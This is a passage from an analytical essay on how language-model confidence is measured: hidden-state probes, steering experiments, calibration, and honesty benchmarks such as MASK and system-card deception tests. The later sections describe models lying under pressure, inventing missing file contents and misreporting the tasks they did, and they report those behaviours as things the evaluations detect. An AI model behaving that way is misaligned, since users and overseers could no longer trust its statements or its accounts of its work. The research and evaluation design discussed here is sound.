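Tran's estimators nearly agree on the order of the four messages, but this isn't strong evidence for a single confidence either, because with only three clearly different conditions they could agree by chance. Psychologists had a similar dispute after Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019), in *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*, found that much of the evidence for multiple mental processes disappeared under state-trace analysis. Ashby (2019), in *State-trace analysis misinterpreted and misapplied*, replied that this result was not evidence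 for or against a single process.

Chance can also create apparent differences. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett (2022) found apparent evidence of two mechanisms in an artificial neural network that had only one, and attributed it to ordinary variation in the network's performance. The risk is greater when researchers compare many estimators, messages and models, as Tran did after the original predictions had failed.

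A more decisive experiment would vary the strength of the model's evidence in several steps while keeping the rest of the conversation the same. For example, the user could reply once, in a message of fixed length, with a source whose stated reliability ranged from very poor to excellent across trials. Estimators that measure the same construct should rise or fall together, even if by different amounts. If a reliable estimator stayed flat while the others changed with the evidence, that would support a separate construct much more strongly than opposite movements after a user asks the same question again.

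## Do hidden states hold one confidence signal or more?

Each message in Tran's dialogues could change the model's confidence and also disrupt the methods for measuring it. Researchers with access to a model's hidden states can instead look for confidence signals there, then change a hidden state without changing the conversation.

### Two nearly perpendicular directions

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for two signals in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, one for how likely the model is to be right and one for its stated confidence. They prompted the models in three ways: to solve a problem, to rate their chance of solving it from 0 to 100 without trying, and to give a rating and then a solution.

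For the first signal, they had the model answer each question 50 times and recorded the share of right answers. They then fitted a probe to predict this share from the hidden state at the end of the solve-only prompt, before the model wrote anything. The probe used ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, its score correlated at 0.80 with the binned share of right answers. For the second signal, they fitted a similar probe to predict the stated rating from hidden states in the rating-only prompt. On new questions, the first probe explained up to 55% of the variance in the share of right answers, and the second explained up to 85% of the variance in the stated rating.

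We can picture a probe's weights as an arrow, or direction, in a space with thousands of dimensions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions line up:

cosine = (w₁ · w₂) / (length of w₁ × length of w₂)

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. For the two probes, it stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar infer that the model probably represents its chance of being right and its stated confidence in separate parts of the hidden-state space. On their account, models are overconfident because they don't use a signal they already have. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites the result as a dissociation between the two signals.

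### Can perpendicular probes measure the same thing?

If two probes measure one quantity, their scores should rise and fall together across questions. The cosine doesn't test this, because the correlation between two scores also depends on how the hidden states vary:

correlation = (w₁ᵀ Σ w₂) / √((w₁ᵀ Σ w₁) × (w₂ᵀ Σ w₂))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, which shows how much each number in a hidden state varies and how much each pair of numbers varies together. The correlation equals the cosine for every pair of probes only if all the numbers have the same variance and none are correlated.

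Suppose a hidden state has just two numbers, x and y, which are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 3 and 1. The accuracy probe computes x + y and the rating probe computes x − y. Their weights are (1, 1) and (1, −1), so the cosine is 0. These are their scores on four questions:

| Question | x | y | Accuracy probe, x + y | Rating probe, x − y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
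| 2 | 3 | −1 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | −3 | 1 | −2 | −4 |
| 4 | −3 | −1 | −4 | −2 |

The scores correlate at (9 − 1) / (9 + 1) = 0.8. The probes give y opposite signs, but x varies much more than y and dominates both scores. Conversely, probes that compute x + y and x − 9y have a cosine of −0.62, but their scores are uncorrelated.

Neuroscientists have met this problem when reading mental states from brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes one sensor that records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another that records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second reading from the first, so it gives both sensors equally large weights even though the second records none of the brain signal. To find where a signal appears, Haufe and colleagues multiply the weights by the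 covariance matrix. In the two-number example, this gives directions proportional to (9, 1) and (9, −1), whose cosine is 0.98.

A cosine near zero is also unsurprising in a large space. A hidden state in Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 numbers, and the cosine between two random directions in a space that size has a standard deviation of about 0.02. Even directions that have the same effect can be far apart. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, used three methods to find a direction that separates refusals from wrong answers in Qwen3-1.7B. The three directions were 50° to 81° apart (81° is a cosine of 0.16), yet pushing the hidden state along any of them made the model begin a refusal on most questions it had answered wrongly.

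### Stronger tests of the separation

Comparing single directions could miss shared structure, so Miao and Ungar ran further tests that used the same hidden states for both signals. They found ten directions that predicted accuracy and ten that predicted the rating. The average angle between the two sets was 76° to 80°, about the same as for random sets, but angles have the same weakness as the cosine.

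Their other tests are more informative. They took the first five directions from each set and looked for the weighted combinations that correlated most strongly. The highest correlation at any layer was 0.40, and at most layers it was between 0.23 and 0.36. The rating probe kept 96% to 99% of its explained variance when they removed all ten accuracy directions, and the accuracy probe kept 72% to 96% when they removed the rating directions. The two probes therefore measure mostly different things, and the correlations are far below the 0.8 in the invented example.

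But this separation may add little to what we could already infer from the models' behaviour. If both probes predicted their targets perfectly, their scores would correlate as strongly as the stated ratings correlate with accuracy. Small models' ratings are a poor guide to accuracy, so probes trained on the two should give weakly related scores. The tests do show that the hidden states contain information about accuracy that the ratings don't reflect. This is evidence about whether stated confidence agrees with an internal reading, but not about whether the internal readings agree with one another.

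The accuracy probe may not measure confidence either. It uses the hidden state from before the model answers, so it may mostly detect hard questions. Miao and Ungar didn't compare the probe with a classifier that uses only the question's words.

### The reversal under a joint prompt

Miao and Ungar also computed directions by subtracting the average hidden state for low ratings from the average for high ratings, and did the same for low and high accuracy. Under the rating-only prompt, the cosine between these two directions reached +0.26 at layer 21. This figure is probably a better guide than the 0.04, because differences between averages are close to what Haufe and colleagues' correction produces.

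When the prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, the cosine was negative at every layer and fell to −0.63 at layer 15. Miao and Ungar call this the "reasoning contamination effect". They suggest that signs of effort in the hidden state raise the model's confidence on problems that are hard for it.

The timing makes this explanation doubtful. The joint prompt asks for the rating first, and Miao and Ungar say they took all hidden states from the end of the prompt. The model had not started solving the problem by then, so only preparation for solving it could have had an effect. A simpler possibility is that, under this prompt, the model gave its high ratings to kinds of problems it often gets wrong. The two differences would then point in opposite directions even if the model represented accuracy and confidence just as before.

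### Steering stated confidence

Miao and Ungar tested whether the rating direction affects the model's output by steering, which means adding a direction to the hidden state while the model runs. They asked for a rating of each question with 11 versions of the prompt, most of which included an instruction about how cautious to be, such as "assign confidence below 20 for most problems". For each question, they subtracted the average hidden state for ratings below 25 from the average for ratings above 75, then averaged these differences across questions. The table shows the average stated confidence on mathematics problems after they added the resulting direction. A strength of 0.75 means the added direction was three-quarters as long as a typical hidden state.

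| Model | Strength −0.75 | No steering | Strength +0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 23.1 | 64.7 | 99.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.2 | 45.3 | 85.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.3 | 66.0 | 92.5 |

A direction found on mathematics problems also worked on trivia and exam questions, although its effect on Qwen was much smaller there. Directions found in the base models also worked in the instruction-tuned models.

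Miao and Ungar compare different ratings of the same question, which controls for difficulty and topic. They say it also controls for the framing of the prompt, but they varied the framing to get the different ratings. The direction may therefore largely represent an instruction to give high or low numbers, in which case steering along it would change the rating without changing any judgement about the answer.

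They then used the accuracy probe to choose a steering strength for each question, so that the stated confidence would match the probe's estimate. This reduced the calibration error on mathematics problems from 35.1 to 3.3 percentage points for Mistral, from 14.9 to 3.7 for Llama and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen. The method is useful for improving calibration, but any good outside predictor of accuracy could have supplied the targets, so the improvement doesn't show that the models had their own confidence signal and failed to report it.

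One of their results counts against full independence. When the model rated and solved a problem together, steering its stated confidence also lowered its accuracy, and stronger steering lowered accuracy more. Strong steering may damage any computation, but even a small change to one direction can affect another. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found that intervening on one of two perpendicular refusal directions changed how strongly later layers represented the other.

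### How a model produces a stated confidence

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, asked whether a model forms its stated confidence only when prompted for a rating, or forms it while processing the answer and retrieves it later. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. Their prompt contained a question and the model's own earlier answer, followed by a line break, instructions for rating confidence, and "Confidence:".

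The line break is the important position. A language model processes each token using only the tokens before it, so the hidden state there can't reflect the later request for a rating. If changing that hidden state changes the rating, the model must already have stored something relevant. The researchers intervened in several ways:

| Intervention | What they did | Result at the line break |
|---|---|---|
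| Steering | Added the difference between the average hidden states for high and low ratings | Ratings rose or fell, most strongly at layers 21–25 |
| Patching | Disrupted the answer's tokens, which lowered the rating, then restored the original hidden state at one position | About 24% of the lost confidence returned |
| Noising | Replaced the hidden state with an average one | Ratings changed in some cases |
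| Swapping | Inserted the hidden state from a different question | Ratings moved towards the other question's rating |

The same interventions at the next token had almost no effect. They also worked at the final colon, but at later layers, as we would expect if the model first stores the judgement at the line break and then passes it to the colon.

Kumaran and colleagues' steering is better evidence of a judgement than Miao and Ungar's. They built their direction only from correct answers that were all rated with the same prompt, so neither correctness nor an instruction to be cautious can explain it. The vectors they added were also only 6% or 15% as long as a typical hidden state. In the swaps, a hidden state from a low-rated question lowered a high rating more than one from another high-rated question did, so the line break probably stores more than the content of the answer.

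They traced the route by blocking attention, the mechanism through which one token's hidden state draws on earlier tokens. With a short prompt, stopping the final colon from attending to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did. Stopping the colon from attending to the line break changed about 21%. Stopping the line break from attending to the answer changed about 20%, and did so at earlier layers. So the model seems to evaluate its answer at the line break and retrieve the result when it gives a rating.

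These effects are partial, and Kumaran and colleagues describe this route as dominant but not the only one. With the longer prompt, blocking the direct route from the line break to the colon had no effect, apparently because the information could also travel through the instructions in between. The model was reading back an answer that the prompt described as its own. The experiments therefore show that it evaluates such an answer without being asked, but not that it made the same evaluation when it first wrote the answer.

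### First-order and second-order confidence

Kumaran and colleagues also asked what the stored judgement contains. They borrowed a distinction from decision neuroscience that Fleming and Daw set out mathematically in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (2017). A person sees dots that move right (d = 1) or left (d = −1). The brain gets a noisy signal X, drawn from a normal distribution with mean d and standard deviation σ, and the person answers "right" if X is above 0.

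On a first-order account, confidence comes from the same signal as the choice. If both directions are equally likely, the probability that the choice is correct is

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−2|X| / σ²))

With σ = 1 and X = 0.5, the person answers "right" with a confidence of 0.73. Confidence can't fall below 0.5, because any signal that favoured the other answer would also have changed the choice. But people who take such tests often realise immediately after answering that they made a mistake.

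On a second-order account, confidence comes from inferring whether the choice was correct, using the choice itself and a second signal that has a correlation of ρ with the first. Suppose σ is 1 for both signals, ρ is 0, the person has answered "right" and the second signal is −1. Based on the second signal alone, the chance of rightward motion would be 0.12. The choice raises this to 0.42, because it implies that the first signal was above 0. The person therefore thinks the answer is more likely wrong than correct. If ρ is 1 and both signals are equally noisy, the second-order account reduces to the first-order one.

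On a first-order account, a language model's stated confidence is a readout of its answer's token probabilities. A low rating is consistent with this account, because a model choosing among many answers can give its best one a probability of only 0.3. A better test is whether ratings depend on anything besides token probabilities. In Gemma, six summaries of the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in ratings, and adding the hidden state at the line break explained another 38%.

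Noise in the ratings doesn't explain why token probabilities account for only 10% of their variance. Gemma's ratings of the same answers in two different prompts correlated at 0.63. If we treat this correlation as the ratings' reliability, token probabilities still explain only about 16% (0.10 / 0.63) of the reliable variance. Interventions on the token just before the answer, where the model computes the probabilities for the answer's first token, also left the ratings unchanged. Both results are evidence against the ratings being a simple readout of token probabilities.

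Kumaran and colleagues conclude that stated confidence reflects a "richer evaluation" of how well the answer fits the question, but it is less clear that this evaluation is better. The rating is computed partly from the hidden state at the line break, so that state should help predict the rating whatever the rating means. The average log-probability of the answer's tokens predicted correctness slightly better than the ratings did (AUROC 0.75 against 0.71). In Kumaran's later commit-or-abstain study, the part of the ratings unrelated to token probability predicted correctness at close to chance. Fleming and Daw's model allows for this, because its second signal may be just a noisy copy of the first.

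A second-order account therefore doesn't settle whether confidence is one construct. It has two internal signals, but both are evidence about whether the answer is right. If the correlation between them, ρ, is high, treating them as two measures of one quantity would lose little information. If it is low, an evaluator has to decide which signal the model's stated confidence should match.

### Signals that carry over

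A probe is better evidence of a general confidence signal if it also works on material unlike its training data. In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) trained a correctness probe on a model's answers to French questions and applied it unchanged to other languages. The table gives AUROCs for Qwen3 8B on open factual questions.

| Language | Probe trained on French | Token-probability confidence | Verbalized confidence |
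|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Russian | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Japanese | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

The French-trained probe did as well in Russian as one trained on Russian, although the two languages use different scripts. In Japanese, it scored 0.23 below a probe trained on Japanese. On a second set of questions, derived from exams, it reached 0.72 in Japanese, so the size of the drop depends on the material.

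Transfer across languages shows that a probe hasn't merely memorised French words, but the probe could still be recognising difficulty. A model's middle layers represent a question in similar ways in different languages, so a probe that has learned that questions on some topic are hard in French could recognise the topic in Spanish. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question would show whether the probe detects more than the question's difficulty.

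A confidence signal might also carry over from one stage of answering to the next. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2027) trained a correctness probe on hidden states from after the answer, then trained a second probe to predict the first one's scores from hidden states before the answer. Averaged over five open models, the second probe had an AUROC of 0.731 on factual questions, compared with 0.696 for an ordinary correctness probe on states before the answer and 0.756 for the first probe. The three probes ranked in the same order on logic and mathematics.

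So the hidden state before the answer contains some of what a probe can read afterwards. But part of the improvement could come from better training data. A "right" or "wrong" label for one answer is a noisy indication of how likely the model was to succeed, while the first probe's score is a smoother estimate of that probability. Kale's probes worked on new datasets of the same kind but did much worse on other kinds, such as when moved from factual recall to mathematics. If there is a single confidence signal, these probes don't read it in a form that holds for every task.

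### Do probes add to output probabilities?

If hidden states hold a separate confidence signal, a probe should find information in them that the output probabilities lack. Many studies don't test this because their baseline is too weak. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), for example, reports that a probe reached an AUROC of 0.881 when predicting, before a model wrote any code, whether its program would pass its tests. Prompt length alone reached 0.657. The probe therefore uses more than length, but other signs of difficulty could account for the difference.

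Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, compared several attempts at the same programming problem, so difficulty was the same for each attempt. They mostly studied diffusion models, which revise a whole program over several steps instead of writing it token by token.

| Model | Probe AUROC | Best output-based AUROC | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffuCoder-7B | 0.842 | 0.838 | 19 |
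| Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.677 | 0.703 | 56 |

The probes had no clear advantage, even though the researchers picked the best layer using the same data they report results on. But the samples are small, and testing whether combining the two scores improves the prediction would be more informative.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tested whether hidden states add to token probabilities at the line where the model states its final answer. Token probabilities alone had an AUROC of 0.530, and adding hidden states raised it to 0.683. Adding simple features of the question instead raised it to 0.681. Using all three raised the AUROC from 0.681 to 0.734, but the confidence interval for that gain just included zero. Most of what the hidden states seemed to add was therefore also available from the question.

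The answer seems to vary between models. Kazei compared probes with classifiers that use only features of the prompt. For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe predicted whether answers were correct at most 3 percentage points more accurately than the classifier on Kazei's own questions. For Llama 3.2 3B, the probe was 21 to 25 points more accurate on two standard sets of factual questions, and it kept about 81% of this advantage when applied to a different set. Kazei suggests that training may explain the difference, because Llama's developers trained it to refuse questions that it tended to answer confidently and wrongly. The classifiers did not use token probabilities, so some of Llama's signal may also be visible in its output.

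These comparisons give little support for a strong confidence signal that exists only in hidden states. They are consistent with a single signal that appears in both places, but also with two weak signals that predict correctness about equally well.

### What interventions add

A probe can find information that the model never uses. In Gemma, Kumaran and colleagues could predict the rating from the hidden state one token after the line break, but changing that hidden state had no effect. Two probes could likewise correlate because of information that doesn't affect what the model says or does.

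Miglani and colleagues similarly found that a probe could tell good programs from bad ones, but steering DiffuCoder along the probe's direction didn't make it write better ones. The model solved 43% of problems without steering, 39% when pushed in the "correct" direction, and 30% when pushed the opposite way. This suggests that a probe's accuracy is little evidence that its direction causes what it predicts. The experiment isn't a test of confidence, because making the model more confident wouldn't fix its programs either.

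Successful steering also needs a control. When Kazei steered Qwen3-1.7B towards refusal, it began its replies with refusal phrases, but only about a third became actual refusals. Making the model start with the same phrase, without steering its hidden state, produced the same share, so the steering had changed little beyond the opening words. Steering a confidence rating could also affect only the number the model is about to write, so changes at the line break, long before the rating, are better evidence than changes at the final colon.

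Interventions can show where part of the error in stated confidence arises. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced inflated ratings to a circuit, a small set of connected components inside the model, and improved calibration by intervening on it. Some of the inflation therefore looks like a method effect, since it can change without affecting how likely the model is to be right.

A failed intervention is harder to interpret, because a signal can influence the rating even if removing one copy of it changes nothing. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model, restoring or swapping the hidden state after the answer affected the rating, but replacing it with an average did not. Kumaran and colleagues found similar information throughout the reasoning trace, especially near its end, so the model could probably get it from there.

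None of these interventions tests whether stated confidence and the other estimators have a common cause. A change at the line break can't affect the answer's token probabilities, because the answer comes before it. A change at the end of the question could affect the token probabilities, the agreement among sampled answers and the later rating. Miao and Ungar's accuracy probe reads the hidden state at that point, but they report steering only along the rating direction. Steering along the accuracy direction and recording all three measures would test for a common cause directly, as long as the steering didn't also change how well the model answers.

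## What do honesty evaluations take to be the model's belief?

Anyone who tests a model's honesty needs a reference measure to stand in for what the model believes. Many evaluators don't describe this measure as an estimator of belief or confidence, but it determines which statements they count as dishonest.

### Honesty, accuracy and calibration

A model is accurate if what it believes is true, and honest if it states what it believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses the 2020 US poverty rate, which was 11.4%, as an example. A model that gives this figure when asked plainly, but writes in a press statement that the rate was below 5%, has an accurate belief but makes a dishonest statement. A model that believed the rate was 8% and said so would be inaccurate but honest.

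A model's stated confidence can also be calibrated without being honest. Suppose a model's internal confidence is 90% on half of its answers and 30% on the other half, and those answers are right 90% and 30% of the time. If its stated confidence is always 60%, it is perfectly calibrated, because 60% of all its answers are right. But on every answer, its stated confidence differs from its internal confidence by 30 percentage points.

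The table lists the reference used in each common kind of evaluation. Accuracy and calibration tests include no measure of belief.

| Kind of evaluation | What evaluators test | What they compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy benchmark | The answer | The correct answer |
| Calibration test | Stated confidence | How often the model is right |
| Test of admitting ignorance | Whether the model says "I don't know" | How often its sampled answers are correct |
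| Test of lying under pressure | A statement made under pressure | The model's answers to neutral questions |
| Test of reports about a task | The model's account of its work | What happened during the task |
| Faithful-uncertainty test | How sure the wording sounds | Sampling consistency |
| Decision test | A reported probability | The model's decisions |

Testing whether a model admits ignorance goes back at least to *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023). They define an honest model as one that answers the questions it knows and admits that it doesn't know the rest. Since they couldn't observe what a model knows, they sampled several answers to each question and counted the question as known if the share of correct answers reached a threshold. This share is close to what Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) estimates.

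Like Cacioli's screen, this test depends on the correct answer, so it penalises a model for sincere mistakes.

### Neutral answers as the reference

The MASK benchmark avoids this problem by comparing a model's statements with its own answers in another setting. Ren and colleagues built it from 1,500 examples, most of them centred on a proposition whose truth they know. The evaluation has four steps:

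1. A pressure prompt, written by a person, gives the model a reason to state something false, for example by asking it to draft publicity for an organisation that the facts would embarrass.
2. A neutral prompt asks about the same proposition without any pressure. The researchers put this question three times, and for yes-or-no propositions they add two indirect questions about related details.
3. A second language model, acting as a judge, works out which value of the proposition each reply commits to. If the neutral answers agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief. If they conflict, or the model doesn't know, they record "no belief".
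4. A program compares the statement made under pressure with the belief, and counts a lie if they differ. It also compares the belief with the truth, which gives a separate accuracy score.

The honesty score is 100% minus the percentage of lies. Replies that dodge the question and items without a consistent belief don't count as lies, but they stay in the total. This can inflate the scores of weak models, as three of the early-2025 results show (all figures are percentages).

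| | Honest | Lie | Evasive or no belief | Honesty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6 | 26.6 | 25.8 | 73.4 |
| GPT-4o | 21.8 | 44.5 | 33.7 | 55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9 | 13.1 | 73.0 | 86.9 |

The smallest model had the best honesty score, though it gave the fewest honest answers. Ren and colleagues found that models trained with more computing power tended to have lower honesty scores (ρ = −0.60). When they dropped the items on which a model had no belief, this correlation weakened but stayed negative.

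MASK's reference is a version of sampling consistency with only two values, belief and no belief. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a neutral question with probability 0.9 each time, independently. Three answers will agree only 73% of the time, so the model will seem to have no belief the other 27%. A model that is evenly split will give three matching answers 25% of the time and seem to have a belief by chance. The two indirect questions reduce that risk to about 6% if the model is equally split on them.

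Because the reference belief has no degrees of confidence, MASK can detect a false statement but not an overconfident one. A model that gives the same answer under pressure as in the neutral prompt passes, even if it says "certainly" when it is only 65% sure.

The comparison also assumes that pressure changes what the model states but not what it believes. Ren and colleagues left out prompts that claim new evidence, since these could reasonably change a model's beliefs. But in Tran's dialogues, a bare contradiction from the user sharply lowered P(True). MASK measures belief outside the pressured conversation, so it can't distinguish a lie from a change in belief.

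Ren and colleagues found some evidence that these were lies. After GPT-4o replied under pressure, they asked it a follow-up question designed to take it out of its role. Its admissions and denials of lying matched the benchmark's verdicts in 83.6% of cases. However, the admissions are also the model's own statements. A model that gave the same false answer with and without pressure would pass MASK.

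### What developers test

Developers also use MASK. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a MASK honesty rate of 95.4% for that model, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Differences between scores this close to the maximum are hard to interpret. When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, their labels matched the automated ones 86.4% of the time. Unless newer automated judges are considerably more accurate, labelling errors could outnumber the remaining lies.

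Anthropic's card also reports that Mythos Preview rejected false premises 80.0% of the time. Accepting a false premise is dishonest only if the model recognises it as false, so this test needs to check what the model believes by asking it directly. Without that check, the test compares the model's responses with the truth rather than with the model's beliefs, so it partly measures knowledge.

Another of Anthropic's tests uses the model's own context as the reference. A model fails if it claims to have tools that nobody gave it, or invents the contents of a missing file. OpenAI seems to use similar references. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists "Coding Deception" and "Broken Search Tool" among its tests of deceptive interactions with users, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has one named "Blocker Deception". The names suggest that evaluators compare the model's account of a task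 with what happened, such as whether the search tool worked.

This kind of reference needs no estimator of confidence. If an error message from the search tool is in the model's context, evaluators can reasonably assume that the model has the information. MASK uses the same approach in one of its six categories, where a system prompt privately gives the model the facts and the researchers skip the neutral questions. The assumption can fail because a model may overlook something in a long context. The approach also works only for statements about the context or the task, so it can't test whether a model's internal confidence about a historical date matches the confidence it expresses.

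### Sampling consistency as the reference

Faithful-uncertainty tests measure degrees of confidence. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) calls a response faithful if the confidence it expresses matches how much the model's sampled answers agree. "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer again.

They consider this a more realistic goal than eliminating errors, because confidence scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones well enough. They simulated a model that is wrong on 25% of questions and has a confidence score with an AUROC of 0.71. To bring its errors down to 5%, it would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. If it hedged instead, it could still give those answers.

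For each claim A in a response, the researchers draw K more responses and calculate

confidence(A) = 1 − (number of samples that contradict A) / K

They then have a language model estimate the claim's decisiveness, which is the probability that a reader would assign to it from the wording alone. The faithfulness of the response is

faithfulness = 1 − average over claims of |decisiveness(A) − confidence(A)|

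If a model says flatly that construction of the Berlin Wall began in 1961, the decisiveness is close to 1. If 2 of 10 samples give other years, the confidence is 0.8 and so is the faithfulness. Saying "I think it was 1961" instead might lower the decisiveness to 0.75 and raise the faithfulness to 0.95.

Counting contradictions can give a very different result from counting matching answers. In the headache example, acetaminophen had a sampling consistency of 0.3, but the samples that named ibuprofen don't contradict that answer, since both drugs work. A careful judge would therefore put the confidence close to 1, and the statement "I'm 75% sure" would count as underclaiming instead of overclaiming.

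To score a whole dataset, Yona and colleagues use a metric called cMFG, which averages faithfulness at each level of confidence from 0 to 1 and weights the levels equally. With a simple average, a model that always sounded certain would score well on any dataset where its confidence was high. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) gives the same reason for preferring cMFG.

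A model that always sounds certain has a faithfulness score equal to its confidence, and these scores average 0.5. Yona and colleagues treat 0.5 as the baseline for any model whose decisiveness is independent of its confidence. They report that leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, which they take as weak alignment between decisiveness and confidence.

That baseline holds only for models that always sound completely sure or completely unsure. If a model's decisiveness is always d, then

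cMFG = 1 − (d² + (1 − d)²) / 2

| Decisiveness of every answer | cMFG |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.72 | 0.70 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 |

A model that sounded 50% confident in every answer would score 0.75 and beat the leading models, even though such uniform hedging is uninformative, as Yona and colleagues warn. A score between 0.5 and 0.7 therefore doesn't show that a model's wording follows its confidence at all. Evaluators should also report how strongly decisiveness and confidence correlate.

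The metric's average for a confidence bin is unstable when few answers fall into it. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore introduces a newer version, cMFG*, which puts an equal number of answers in each bin and covers only the range of confidence the model uses. This changes the baseline. If the range is 0.6 to 1, a model that always sounds certain scores 0.8. The paper also bases its decisiveness scores on studies of how people perceive hedges.

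A model might use hedges consistently but not in the way people do. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tests this on 13 models and 11 datasets. For each phrase, such as "I think", the paper averages the sampling consistency of the sentences in which a model used it. If the phrase has a stable meaning for the model, this average should predict the consistency of new sentences that contain it.

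It did so fairly well within a dataset, with an average error of 0.08 to 0.16. On other datasets the error was 0.12 to 0.29, and for GPT-5 it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. Most models ranked the phrases similarly across datasets, but much of that agreement came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. So how people read the hedges doesn't fully explain the gap between wording and sampling consistency.

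A high faithfulness score doesn't establish that sampling consistency is the right reference. Sampling consistency depends on the temperature, so the same hedge can be faithful at one setting and unfaithful at another. Further training can also make a model's answers more uniform, and Yona and colleagues suggest that the model before that training often captures its knowledge better. An evaluator who agreed would have to compare the model's statements with samples from an earlier version.

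Yona and colleagues also worry that a model could learn a rule of thumb, such as hedging whenever a question mentions something obscure. Its wording would then match its sampling consistency fairly well, because both depend on the question's difficulty, even if the model had no access to its own confidence.

### Decisions as the reference

We often judge what a person believes by what they do. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, apply this idea to models. They describe a patient and ask a model for the probability that the patient has a certain condition. In a separate conversation, they describe the same patient and ask the model to decide whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out, or defer. They then test whether a roughly rational agent that believed the reported probability could have made the same decisions.

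One requirement is conditional independence. Among patients with the same reported probability, the decision should carry no further information about who is ill:

decision ⊥ illness | reported probability

Suppose a model reports a 30% chance of illness for each of 100 patients, of whom 30 are ill. It diagnoses the condition in 40 patients, and 20 of them are ill, compared with only 10 of the other 60. Since the model gave every patient the same probability but was more likely to diagnose those who were ill, its diagnoses used information that it left out of its reports.

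Researchers who elicit beliefs from people usually have to assume something about their preferences, for instance that they want more money. Nobody knows what a language model values, if anything, so Yamin and colleagues allow for any preferences. Their agent chooses the probability q(a) of each action to maximise

sum over actions of q(a) × (expected value of a, given the belief) − C(q)

Here C is a penalty term that allows for randomness, caution or a habit of choosing some default action. The patient's details affect this formula only through the agent's belief. Two patients with the same probability of illness must therefore get the same action probabilities, whatever the agent values, so its preferences cannot explain the pattern in the 30% group.

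The argument requires that the value of an action can depend on whether the patient is ill, but not on the patient's other details. Otherwise, an agent could value whatever it did for each patient, and any behaviour would fit any belief.

The other requirement is monotonicity. As the reported probability rises, the model should move towards actions that are worth more when the patient is ill. Let d(a) be the value of action a for an ill patient minus its value for a healthy one. The index

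index(p) = sum over actions of q(a | p) × d(a)

must then never fall as p increases. The researchers don't know d(a), so they search for values between 0 and 1 that make the index rise as steadily as possible. In this invented example, the best values are 0 for ruling the condition out, 0.6 for deferring and 1 for diagnosing it.

| Reported probability | Rule out | Defer | Diagnose | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
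| 0.1 | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 30% | 50% | 20% | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0% | 30% | 70% | 0.88 |

The test statistic is the smallest step, which is 0.38. A negative value would mean that no preferences could make the decisions follow the reports.

Yamin and colleagues prove that a model meets both requirements if and only if some near-rational agent that holds the reported beliefs would behave exactly as the model does.

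The researchers tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four tasks with 200 cases each. The heart disease and diabetes cases came from real patient data, and the cases of fever and crying in children came from probability models built by a paediatric expert. All 16 combinations of model and task violated conditional independence. To see how much this mattered, they predicted each patient's condition from the reported probability, then added the decision as a second predictor.

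| | Average fall in prediction error | Average monotonicity statistic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 0.052 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 0.112 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 0.074 |

Adding the decision clearly improved the prediction in only 8 of the 16 combinations, including all four on heart disease. Nine combinations clearly satisfied monotonicity, six were consistent with a weaker form of it, and only Llama on the fever task violated it. So for the stronger models, the reported probability captures most of the information about the patient that their decisions contain.

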